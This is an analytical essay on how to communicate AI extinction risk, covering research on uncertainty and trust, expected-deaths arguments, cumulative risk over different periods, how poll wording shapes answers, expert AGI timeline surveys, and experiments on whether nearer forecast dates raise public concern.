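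The sentence set no limits on the error, so readers could reasonably imagine a large one. The result therefore doesn't show that people prefer numbers to words. Single words had little effect. Readers thought the figure no less certain when an article said "an estimated 116,000" than when it said "116,000".

The fifth experiment took place on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of a real article answered questions about it. Some versions gave the unemployment rate as 3.9 per cent, and another added "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Readers who saw the range thought the figure a little less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians about as much as other readers did.

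All of these figures described the present or the past, while warnings about AI describe the future. In May 2020, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, gave 2,309 British adults either an estimate of the past week's daily deaths from Covid-19 or a forecast for the coming week. The forecast was 591 a day, with a range from 371 to 1,081. Adding a range did not significantly reduce trust in either number. Adding a sentence that admitted uncertainty reduced trust in the number by about 0.25 SD across the two periods, but had no significant effect on trust in the people who produced it.

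Lauren Howe and her colleagues (2019) showed 1,174 American adults a prediction about sea level a century ahead, according to Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019). Some read only that the oceans would rise about 4 feet. Others also read that the rise could be as little as 1 foot or as much as 7, and the share with high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points larger in this group. Half of all respondents then read that storm surges could make the effects worse "in unpredictable ways". With that addition, the share with high trust was 4.9 points smaller than among people who had read only the single estimate.

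It is safer to conclude that the admission about storm surge cancelled the benefit of the range than that people accept uncertainty with limits but respond badly to uncertainty without them. The storm surge statement also introduced a new danger, so it differed from the range in more than one way. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) lists the version with the storm surge as having no significant effect.

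Gustafson and Rice reviewed 68 experiments with a total of 38,947 participants and sorted them by the kind of uncertainty in the message. Ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none. Statements about gaps in knowledge had mixed effects. Messages about disagreement among experts caused most of the harm to belief and credibility, and never had a positive overall effect. This is a problem for AI warnings because leading researchers disagree openly about extinction. A speaker can give her own range without drawing attention to the dispute, but a journalist will probably mention it.

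The review counted positive and negative results without averaging their size, and many of the experiments were small. Later reviews that averaged effect sizes found weaker patterns. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, found that admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility by 0.09 SD, and that expert disagreement made attitudes more negative by 0.12 SD. Ranges and similar figures also made attitudes slightly more negative, though only three studies had measured this. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found that admitting uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the speaker. In 23 of the studies, it made no significant difference.

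So people who warn about AI can probably admit uncertainty without losing the public's trust, though they shouldn't expect to gain much trust by it. AI could be different for two reasons. Most of the studies that Dries and colleagues reviewed used invented situations with no real speaker, whereas people may already have views about Yudkowsky or Anthropic. Most of these experiments also assumed that there was something to measure, such as deaths or a rise in sea level, but many people doubt that AI could kill everyone at all. *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification, risk characterization* warns that sceptics can most easily exploit an admission of uncertainty when it is about whether a hazard exists.

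### The case for sounding surer than one is

Some people might accept all this and still think that a speaker who believes there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction should say "AI will kill everyone". They might argue that confident speakers persuade more people, that audiences either miss hedges or treat them as a reason to wait, and that persuading people matters more than describing one's own beliefs accurately when everyone's life is at stake.

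Good evidence supports the first premise in general. In *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, Howe says that studies in many situations have found people most persuasive when they speak with confidence, an effect psychologists call the confidence heuristic. But in her own experiment, people who read the range for sea level trusted scientists more and also thought the rise was a more serious problem. People know that nobody can predict the next century exactly, so an exact prediction may make them suspicious. Exact predictions about superintelligence, which nobody has seen, could have the same effect.

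The second premise combines two claims with different consequences. If audiences miss hedges, as they seem to have missed "estimated", a speaker loses nothing by including them. Kerr and colleagues cite a similar study in which "may" and "possibly" made statements seem more complex but no less credible. This supports using "may" in a warning, at least as far as persuasion goes.

Hedges that people do notice can make them less willing to act. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* reports trials in Norway and the United States about wearing glasses to avoid catching Covid-19. People were less likely to say they would wear glasses if they had read how uncertain the evidence was. This is probably the best evidence here for overstating certainty, but the uncertainty was about whether the remedy worked, whereas in a warning about AI it is usually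 about the danger. People do act on dangers they consider unlikely, for example by buying insurance.

Even if overstating the risk worked, it would misrepresent what the speaker believes, and people need the probability to decide what to do. Suppose a voter would support a worldwide ban on superintelligence if the chance of extinction were 90 per cent, but would prefer strict safety tests if it were 10 per cent. A scientist who believes the chance is 10 per cent but says that superintelligence will cause extinction gets him to support a policy he would reject if he knew her real estimate. If she thinks his threshold is wrong, she should argue with him about that.

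Overstating the risk also harms other speakers. If people who put it at 10 per cent say "everyone will die", listeners learn to discount the phrase, and someone who is almost certain has no stronger words left. Yudkowsky and Soares do seem to be almost certain, so their title doesn't exaggerate their view, though they may be wrong.

The same objection applies to understatement. A researcher who privately puts the risk at 60 per cent but tells a committee that AI "could pose serious risks" also misleads people about what she believes, and she is less likely to be challenged for it.

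Confident predictions also have a practical drawback, which is that they can fail publicly. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* reports a trial of announcements about Covid-19 vaccines and concludes that expressing certainty can help at first but do damage later if the evidence doesn't justify it.

### When a low probability is enough

If a 10 per cent chance of extinction is already a good reason to act, nobody needs to exaggerate it. The philosopher Huw Price makes a similar argument in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), his response to a 2023 editorial in which *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and attend to the harms that AI causes today. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it.

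Price's argument starts from the harm that mistakes do. Emergency rooms treat many people who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because missing a real one is much worse than wasting a test. Criminal courts risk letting guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse. In both cases, the side whose mistake would do more harm has to meet a higher standard of proof. Dismissing a real risk of extinction could lead to eight billion deaths, while taking a false one seriously wastes time and money. Price concludes that people who want to dismiss the risk have to show that it is extremely improbable, not just unlikely.

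Price compares AI with two kinds of flight to suggest how low the risk from AI should be. NASA managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, but the agency's engineers thought the real risk was about 1 in 100. The *Challenger* shuttle exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could damage its seals. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, which Price offers as a very rough upper limit on an acceptable risk from AI.

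Simple multiplication shows why the limit is so low:

expected deaths = probability of extinction × 8 billion

In a world of 8 billion people, a 10 per cent chance of human extinction equals 800 million expected deaths. A 1 per cent chance equals 80 million, and a 1 in 10 million chance equals 800. These figures leave out future generations, which many people who worry about extinction think matter most.

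One objection to this multiplication is that if a large enough harm can make up for any small probability, someone can justify almost any demand by describing a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger talks Blaise Pascal into handing over his wallet by promising a fantastic reward. Pascal doubts that the mugger will pay, but the mugger can always promise more. A NASA manager, annoyed by the engineers' warnings, asked when they wanted him to launch, "next April?" Price admits that the answer might be "never" if tiny probabilities count.

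Price has two replies. One is that we should consider who is raising the alarm, and for AI they include some of the field's leading scientists. The other is that the probabilities they give are far from tiny. Someone who says 10 per cent, or even 1 per cent, is asking people to act on a much larger chance than one in a trillion.

The second reply works against people who accept that such figures are roughly right but think them too low to matter. It is weaker against someone who thinks the real probability is one in a billion and the experts are guessing. Price answers that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that risk managers often have to rely on contested expert judgement. That is true, but the engineers had designed the part that failed and had data on how it behaved in the cold, whereas experts on superintelligence are judging something that doesn't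 exist yet. A sceptic can reasonably give their figures less weight, though to reach one in a billion she would have to be extraordinarily confident that the experts are wrong.

The argument also supports paying attention to the risk more clearly than it supports any particular policy. Research into whether the danger is real is easy to justify when the expected deaths number 800 million. A permanent ban on advanced AI is harder to justify because it could sacrifice a great deal, including medicines that might have saved many lives. Someone who says "there is a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone" has given a strong reason to look for remedies, but still has to explain why the one they propose would do more good than harm.

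## The period a claim covers: ten years, fifty years, ever

A 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within ten years is a much more urgent warning than a 10 per cent chance that it does so this century. People who miss the period can't tell the two warnings apart, because the number is the same. The share of the public that seems to expect extinction also depends heavily on the period pollsters ask about, and many pollsters don't give one.

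### How a yearly risk builds up

Suppose a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, and that this chance never changes. To find the risk over several years, work out the chance of getting through all of them and subtract it from one:

P(disaster within n years) = 1 − (1 − yearly risk)ⁿ

If the risk of extinction is 1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving ten years is 0.99 to the power of ten, or 90.4 per cent, so the ten-year risk is 9.6 per cent. The risk is 39.5 per cent over fifty years and 63.4 per cent over a century. Adding 1 per cent for each of the fifty years would give 50 per cent, which is too high because each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived the years before it.

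Listeners can use the same sum to compare figures for different periods. If the risk stayed constant, 10 per cent over the next decade would become 41 per cent over fifty years. On the same assumption, 10 per cent over the rest of this century would mean only about 1.4 per cent over the next ten years.

The risk from AI is probably not constant, though. Most people who worry about extinction think the danger depends on when someone builds a superintelligence, and some think it would fall a lot if humanity got through that period. Imagine two scientists who both see a 50 per cent chance that someone ever builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that, if built, it quickly kills everyone. The first sees a 40 per cent chance that it arrives within ten years and a 48 per cent chance within fifty. The second puts these chances at 5 and 30 per cent.

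| | Within ten years | Within fifty years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scientist's risk of extinction | 8% | 9.6% | 10% |
| Second scientist's risk of extinction | 1% | 6% | 10% |
| Constant risk of 1% a year | 9.6% | 39.5% | Close to 100% |

If the two scientists gave only their figure for "ever", they would seem to agree, even though the first would support emergency measures now and the second might reasonably prefer twenty years of research. The bottom row shows a different problem with "ever". Any constant risk, however small, becomes a near certainty if you wait long enough.

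### Per trip or per lifetime

People rarely do this arithmetic in their heads, so the period a speaker chooses can change how dangerous something seems. In 1978 the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein published a study of seat belts, which few Americans then wore. They told some people that a car trip carried about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of death and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disabling injury. They told others that over a lifetime of about 40,000 trips, the chance was 1 in 100 for death and 1 in 3 for a disabling injury. The two descriptions are equivalent, but 39 per cent of the lifetime group expected to wear seat belts more often, compared with 10 per cent of the single-trip group. Seventy-eight per cent of the lifetime group supported compulsory seat belts or airbags, compared with 54 per cent of the single-trip group. The study measured what people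 intended to do, and many people who intend to wear a seat belt forget to.

Floods raise the same issue. A "100-year flood" has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year, but the name suggests that it comes once a century and that a town which has just had one is safe. The chance of at least one during a 30-year mortgage is 26 per cent. Carmen Keller, Michael Siegrist and Heinz Gutscher found in 2006 that Swiss participants saw more danger in a flood risk described over 30 years than in the same risk described per year. Shereen Chaudhry, Michael Hand and Howard Kunreuther later ran six experiments with real money at stake, and found that telling people the risk over a longer period made them more willing to protect themselves. The effect lasted even when people made the decision repeatedly and saw the result each time.

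A shorter period can make a risk sound worse. Sucharita Chandran and Geeta Menon reported in 2004 that people felt more at risk when they read that a hazard struck people "every day" than when they read "every year". Their messages described how often something already happens to somebody, so the shorter period made the hazard sound more frequent. Human extinction has never happened, so a speaker can't say how often it happens, and the seat belt and flood studies are the closer comparison.

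If the findings on drivers and homeowners apply to AI, a speaker who believes the risk is a constant 1 per cent a year would cause more alarm with "a 40 per cent chance within fifty years" than with the yearly figure, though both are honest. But researchers have measured the risks to drivers and homeowners from past crashes and floods, whereas the fifty-year figure for AI depends on the assumption that neither AI nor its regulation will change in that time. A ten-year figure is easier to defend and closer to the period in which today's governments can act.

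### The same public, from 9 to 44 per cent

Two polls from April 2023 show how much the period may matter. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 American adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction within 10 years and within 50. It estimated that 9 per cent of the public thought this at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22 per cent within 50. When YouGov, a polling firm, asked without giving a period, 44 per cent thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity.

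These are shares of people, so the 22 per cent does not mean that the public sees a 22 per cent chance of extinction. The increase from 9 to 22 per cent still makes sense, because someone who sees a 10 per cent chance within ten years might call it "slightly likely" and the 41 per cent chance over fifty years "moderately likely". The jump to 44 per cent is harder to interpret. Rethink Priorities suggests that some of YouGov's respondents had the very distant future in mind, but "somewhat likely" may also be easier to agree with than "moderately likely".

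People don't seem to adjust fully for very long periods. When YouGov asked about the end of humanity from any cause, 18 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely within ten years and 51 per cent within a thousand years. Someone who sees a constant 5 per cent risk per decade should be over 99 per cent sure of extinction within a thousand years. Someone who expects the danger to pass could consistently give a lower figure, but it seems unlikely that so many people had thought it through.

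Other parts of the wording matter too:

- Naming a cause raises concern. Before YouGov mentioned any cause, 43 per cent were at least somewhat concerned about humanity ending. Later in the same poll, 66 per cent were that concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. This is illogical, since anyone who worries about the second should also worry about the first.
- Offering AI as an answer makes people choose it. When Rethink Priorities asked about 1,450 British adults in 2024 to list the three likeliest causes of extinction in the next 100 years, 9 per cent mentioned AI. In an earlier YouGov poll that offered a list, about 17 per cent picked it. Climate change went the other way, from 58 per cent unprompted to 38 per cent on the list, so lists don't simply raise every figure.
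- "Could" and "someday" attract almost everyone. According to WIOD's *Poll* (2023), 75 per cent of Democrats and 78 per cent of Republicans in an August 2023 YouGov poll believed that AI could someday pose a threat to the existence of the human race. People who put the risk at 1 per cent in the next 500 years could agree with that.
- A condition changes the question. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, reports that half of Americans think advanced AI is very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". That is a policy condition, and "significant harm" could mean much less than extinction.

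Rethink Priorities points out that people could take even "how concerned are you?" to be about how probable extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. When it asked how much people worried about AI's negative effects in daily life, 72 per cent answered only a little or not at all.

### Why 53 and then 63 per cent is not a measured rise

In an October 2025 poll by Yahoo and YouGov, 53 per cent of Americans thought AI at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. In a September 2026 poll for the news outlet POLITICO, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk of this. The ten-point difference may not mean that fear of extinction grew over the year, because the first figure is about likelihood and the second is about risk, even though the second poll came days after prominent warnings from inside the AI industry.

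With samples this large, chance would rarely produce such a gap. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 adults, with a margin of error of 3.1 points, and the POLITICO poll surveyed 2,064, with a margin of 2.2. But the questions differed. The earlier poll asked how likely it was that "AI will destroy humanity", according to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'*. The later one asked people to rate the risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Its 63 per cent is made up of 17 per cent who called the risk almost certain, 20 per cent who called it significant and 26 per cent who called it moderate. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none.

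Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent would probably not call it "somewhat likely", but could easily call it a "moderate risk". Such people would count towards the 63 per cent but not the 53 per cent, even if nobody had changed their mind. "Advanced AI" also sounds more dangerous than "AI", and "eventually" makes people think about the distant future.

A third poll shows how misleading such comparisons can be. The survey of registered voters that Jain describes took place between the other two, and only 27 per cent of respondents thought extinction from AI was likely. If the three polls formed a trend, belief would have halved in about seven months and then more than doubled in the next three or four.

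| Date | What people judged | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Extinction from AI at least moderately likely | 10 years | 9% |
| April 2023 | The same | 50 years | 22% |
| April 2023 | AI at least somewhat likely to end humanity | None | 44% |
| October 2025 | At least somewhat likely that AI will destroy humanity | None | 53% |
| May–June 2026 | Likely that humanity goes extinct because of AI | None | 27% |
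| Mid-September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | "Eventually" | 63% |
| Late September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | None | 73% |

The last row, from the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), has the highest figure in the table, 73 per cent, and the weakest claim, "could potentially threaten". Something can threaten human survival without causing extinction, and "potentially" adds a second hedge to "could".

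The October 2025 poll also suggests that many people will call almost anything "somewhat likely". Sixty-one per cent of respondents thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63 per cent thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans couldn't control it. Since these add up to 124 per cent, at least 24 per cent of respondents called both likely. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, but few people who had thought about the subject would expect both.

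To measure change, pollsters have to repeat the same question. Our World in Data notes that this is rare for AI and names YouGov as one of the few sources. YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". In April 2023, 46 per cent were at least somewhat concerned. The figure was 43 per cent that November (YouGov, *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023). It was 37 per cent in March 2025 and 43 per cent in June (YouGov, 2025). Concern did not clearly rise in the first two years, although AI improved greatly.

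Concern did rise after that, at least among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, reports that 61 per cent of liberals were concerned, up from 42 per cent in 2023. Among conservatives the figure went from 45 to 44 per cent. This is much better evidence of a real rise than the gap between 53 and 63, but it also suggests that the rise was far from general.

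### When the public expects advanced AI

Most polls ask whether something will happen but not when. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports on a Swedish survey that asked both. Between June and October 2024, 1,026 adults were asked whether AI would lead to a given development, and those who said yes then chose a period.

| | Within 10 years | 11–20 years | Over 20 years | Never |
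|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57% | 21% | 4% | 17% |
| Very large rise in unemployment | 28% | 11% | 2% | 59% |
| AI doing all jobs as well as humans | 13% | 10% | 5% | 72% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 10% | 14% | 11% | 66% |

In one survey, about a third of Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence at some point, but only a tenth expected it within ten years. A warning that gives a date in the 2030s therefore makes two claims most of them doubt, that it will happen and that it will happen that soon. The survey probably makes the public look more sceptical than it is, because the first question offered only "will" and "will not". Someone who saw a 40 per cent chance would have to pick "will not", which the table counts as "never". The response rate was also low, with only a quarter of the people invited taking part.

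Oddly, more people expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected AI to do every job as well as humans. They may have been thinking of nurses and plumbers, whose work takes manual skill as well as intelligence. Among people who expected superintelligence at all, those who said they knew more about AI tended to expect it slightly later.

Americans' answers about the next decade suggest that they don't expect rapid progress in AI. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adults in spring 2026 how AI compared with professionals at various tasks, both now and in ten years. Thirty-four per cent thought AI was already better than professionals at creating software, and 37 per cent thought it would be in ten years. For translation, the shares were 47 and 45 per cent. Even the largest increases were modest, such as from 22 to 31 per cent for diagnosing illness and from 14 to 22 per cent for driving. Perhaps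 people expect AI to improve without overtaking professionals, or perhaps they answered two long lists of similar questions without much thought. If most Americans expect so little change, they have little reason to fear extinction from AI within ten years.

### Experts and their dates

Wording also affects the answers of AI researchers, who know far more about AI than the public does. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, releasing the results in January 2024. Some estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people ("high-level machine intelligence"). Others estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people ("full automation of labor"). According to Fors Connolly and colleagues, the researchers collectively gave a 50 per cent chance of the first by 2047 and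 of the second by 2116.

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that are better at every task should be better at every occupation. The date given for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. Each researcher answered only one version, so none of them had to give inconsistent dates. The survey also asked about particular jobs before it asked about full automation, which may have led people to think of the jobs that are hardest to automate. Fors Connolly and colleagues acknowledge that their question was closer to the occupation version, and that this may have made Swedes more sceptical.

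Estimates of extinction risk varied less. The median was 5 per cent whether the question gave no period or specified the next 100 years. It rose to 10 per cent when the question named humans losing control of AI as the cause, as it also did in the 2022 survey. Researchers may have thought any disaster would come within a century, so adding the period made no difference. Or they may have had only a vague sense that the risk was small but real, and written a small round number each time.

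The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting events. The institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that outperforms a professional in the top tenth of their occupation on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. If that happened, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

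The "if" makes 2050 easy to misread. It is the halfway point only among futures in which AGI arrives this century. Experts also put a 75 per cent chance on 2065 or earlier, on the same assumption. To find the date by which they see an even chance of AGI overall, we need the point where the conditional figure reaches 62.5 per cent, because 80% × 62.5% = 50%. That falls at roughly 2057 or 2058. (Medians from different questions don't combine exactly, so this is only approximate.)

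The older survey's date of 2047 and this one's 2050 also can't show whether experts now expect AGI later, because the surveys had different participants and definitions. The newer one asked when a panel would agree that AGI existed, which could take longer than building it. On another question, the institute measured change by asking the same 264 experts and superforecasters about AI's impact by 2040 twice, nine months apart. On a ten-point scale of how much technologies change society, where electricity is an 8, the average expert forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

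The public also expected slower technical progress. The institute asked when AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median answers were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. All three groups' forecasts, made in the spring, may already be out of date. They expected AI to handle tasks of between 3 and 3.5 hours at that success rate by the end of 2026, but a new model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that by November public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours half the time, which is an easier standard than 80 per cent.

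### Are such questions worth asking?

Some AI researchers think surveys about extinction do more harm than good. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey because some questions told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built, an assumption not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part but regretted it because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

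Others criticised the choice of respondents. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said the survey left out conferences on AI ethics and probably attracted people who were keen to be heard. Only about 14 per cent of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited answered. Some critics also pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders who worry about extinction.

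Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. She said that she had herself written about the arguments against expecting extinction, and that to address earlier criticism her team had contacted more people and more conferences than before.

A conditional answer is still useful if journalists repeat the condition, which weakens Dietterich's complaint about assumptions. His doubt about careful analysis is harder to answer. The 69-year gap supports it, because researchers with a worked-out view of when machines will replace people should not give such different dates for nearly the same thing. Rethink Priorities similarly warns that polls of the public on such an unfamiliar topic may collect "pseudo-opinions", which people make up on the spot.

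The critics' objections do less to weaken the broader finding that many researchers take the risk seriously. The median was at least 5 per cent in every version of the extinction question, and between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave a figure of 10 per cent or more, depending on the version. Wording could explain the difference between 5 and 10 per cent, but it probably can't explain why so few answered zero. A skewed sample might explain that, since researchers who found the subject silly had little reason to reply. Dietterich would rather see money go into studying each risk carefully. That would give future respondents more to base their answers on, though they would still have to rely partly on judgement because the technology doesn't exist yet.

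## Do nearer dates raise concern?

Few members of the public expect advanced AI within ten years. People who want the public to take the danger seriously may therefore think they should stress how soon it could come. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. A nearer date makes the danger feel closer.
2. People who feel that a danger is closer are more concerned about it.
3. People who are more concerned are more willing to support policies against it.

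Even if all three are true, a nearer date may do very little for policy support, because the effects multiply. Suppose that a nearer date makes the danger feel 0.3 SD closer, that each SD of closeness adds 0.3 SD of concern, and that each SD of concern adds 0.3 SD of policy support. If the date works only in this way, then:

effect on policy support = 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 SD

An experiment would need over 20,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small. Menon and Zhang, who ran the main experiment on AI timelines, had about 600. When a study like theirs finds no effect on policy support, any one of the premises could be false, or they could all be true and the effect too small to detect.

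A nearer date can also change which policies people support, even if their feelings stay the same. A voter who once thought superintelligence was fifty years away and now thinks it is five has a good reason to want a law this year. But a nearer date can make her favour some policies less. Retraining millions of workers takes a long time, so if she believes AI will take most jobs within two years, she may decide it is too late for retraining and prefer a limit on automation.

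### Four kinds of distance

Researchers who study this question usually start from construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman began to develop in the 1990s. According to the theory, people construe, or mentally picture, an event more abstractly the more distant it feels. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, you might think of well-dressed guests and a couple celebrating their love, but the day before, you think about what to wear and how to get there from your hotel.

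The theory covers four kinds of psychological distance. An event can seem distant because it would happen far in the future, far away, or to people unlike you, or because it is unlikely. Human extinction would affect everyone everywhere, so a speaker can mainly change how soon and how likely it sounds.

A nearer date can also make an event seem less likely. Anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2060, so the event can't be more likely by the earlier date. A reader might see a 40 per cent chance that someone builds a superintelligence by 2060 but only a 5 per cent chance by 2030. If a speaker says "by 2030" and doesn't change those estimates, she is describing an event that is closer in time but that the reader thinks is much less likely. The theory doesn't predict whether the closer date or the lower likelihood matters more.

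Construal level theory also doesn't predict that people care more about things that are close. It is a theory about how people think, and concrete thoughts can produce different reactions. Picturing a disaster in detail may frighten someone, while picturing a worldwide ban in detail may make them wonder who would inspect the data centres. In their early work, Liberman and Trope argued that people judge distant plans mainly by how desirable they are, and near ones more by how feasible they are. If so, a speaker whose proposal is attractive in principle but hard to carry out might do better with a distant date.

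### The theory in 78 laboratories

In 1998, Liberman and Trope asked 32 people to imagine doing everyday things either tomorrow or next year. For each activity, participants chose between a concrete description and an abstract one, such as "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house" for locking a door. People who imagined next year chose the abstract description more often, by 0.92 standard deviations. With so few participants, the data were compatible with a difference of anywhere from 0.18 to 1.66 standard deviations.

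Hundreds of experiments on the theory followed, many of them also small. Calderon and colleagues then repeated the 1998 study with 2,941 people and found an effect of 0.08 SD. Out of 19 activities, people thinking about next year chose the abstract description for 9.4 on average, compared with 9.1 for people thinking about tomorrow. The repeat was part of a project in which 78 laboratories tested all four kinds of distance on 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions.

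| Kind of distance | What participants imagined | Difference in how distant it felt | Effect on abstract thinking | Effect in the original study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Activities tomorrow or next year | 0.98 SD | 0.08 SD | 0.92 SD |
| Space | A new home nearby or in a faraway city | 1.22 SD | 0.04 SD | 0.55 SD |
| Social | Someone similar to them or different | 1.58 SD | −0.27 SD | No direct original |
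| Likelihood | A 95% or 5% chance that a friend would move house | 1.98 SD | 0.03 SD | No direct original |

Only the effect of time was significant in the predicted direction, and it was barely significant. It was no longer significant when Calderon and colleagues excluded people who couldn't remember what they had been asked to imagine. The effect of social distance was the opposite of what was predicted, probably because the abstract descriptions were more flattering and people used them for others like themselves. That effect disappeared once the researchers allowed for this.

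An earlier test gave the theory more support. In *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, a preregistered study, Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood had 485 students spend a minute imagining their lives either one day or one year ahead, and found an effect of 0.28 SD. Perhaps distance in time does make people think a little more abstractly if they work at imagining it, but readers of a warning seldom spend a minute picturing the year it mentions.

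The column on felt distance is more encouraging for people who want to use near dates. Calderon and colleagues asked participants how close or distant the wording from one of the other experiments felt. The average distance rating for "next year" was higher than about 84 per cent of the ratings for "tomorrow". So a phrase about time can change how close something feels, as the first premise requires. The project casts doubt on the theory's next step, that feeling close to something makes people think about it concretely.

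Its participants had no reason to doubt the date, though. If a researcher asks you to imagine painting a room tomorrow, you don't object that you have no plans to paint. The date in a warning about AI is a claim, and a reader who thinks it is false may not feel that the danger is any closer. The project also didn't test whether distance affects what people fear or support. Its results make construal level theory a poor reason to expect near dates to raise concern, but near dates could still do so for some other reason.

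### Told that AI would take jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060

Menon and Zhang directly tested the effect of dates in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (*The Journal of Politics*, 2025). In March 2024, they surveyed 2,440 American adults and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups read a short text about "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the economy or society on the scale of the industrial revolution. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), experts in each text predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. One text gave the year as 2026, another 2030 and the third 2060. The fourth group read no timeline.

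Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated how worried they were about losing work and how much they supported policies including limits on automation, a universal basic income, job retraining and more money for AI research.

Menon and Zhang report in their abstract that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss, nor did they increase support for basic income, retraining or limits on automation. Respondents who read about AI expected automation slightly sooner. As a group, though, respondents who had read a text were more concerned about unemployment than the control group.

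Press accounts of the study seem to contradict each other. UC Merced reports both that shorter timelines made people "slightly more anxious" about losing their jobs and that only the 2060 text significantly raised their worry. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that the 2060 text caused more worry than the 2026 one.

Invented figures show how most of this could be true at once. Suppose the texts raised worry by 0.08 SD for 2026, 0.09 SD for 2030 and 0.13 SD for 2060. With about 610 people in each group, an effect has to exceed roughly 0.11 SD to be significant, so only the 2060 text would have a significant effect. The average effect, 0.10 SD, would also be significant, because comparing all 1,830 readers with the 610 people in the control group is more precise and lowers the threshold to about 0.09 SD. The 2026 text would have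 made people slightly more worried, but not by enough to rule out chance.

In this example, the gap between 2060 and 2026 is 0.05 SD, less than half the size needed for significance, so it wouldn't show that the later date works better. The abstract reports no general advantage for near dates, and none of these accounts gives good evidence of an advantage for distant ones. The reliable finding is that reading about AI and jobs made people somewhat more concerned, whichever date they saw.

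According to ScienceBlog, the worry that rose more with the 2060 text was about losing work within the next decade, which supports this reading. A reader who took that date literally would have had less reason to worry about the next ten years, since the experts in the text put the upheaval 36 years away. If the text made her worry more anyway, she probably paid little attention to the year and responded to the thought of AI doing her job.

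### Why the date made so little difference

According to both accounts, the researchers suggest that people found the 2026 forecast hard to believe. In March 2024, a nurse or a teacher could see almost nothing at work that AI had replaced. People can't check a forecast for 2060 against today's workplace in the same way.

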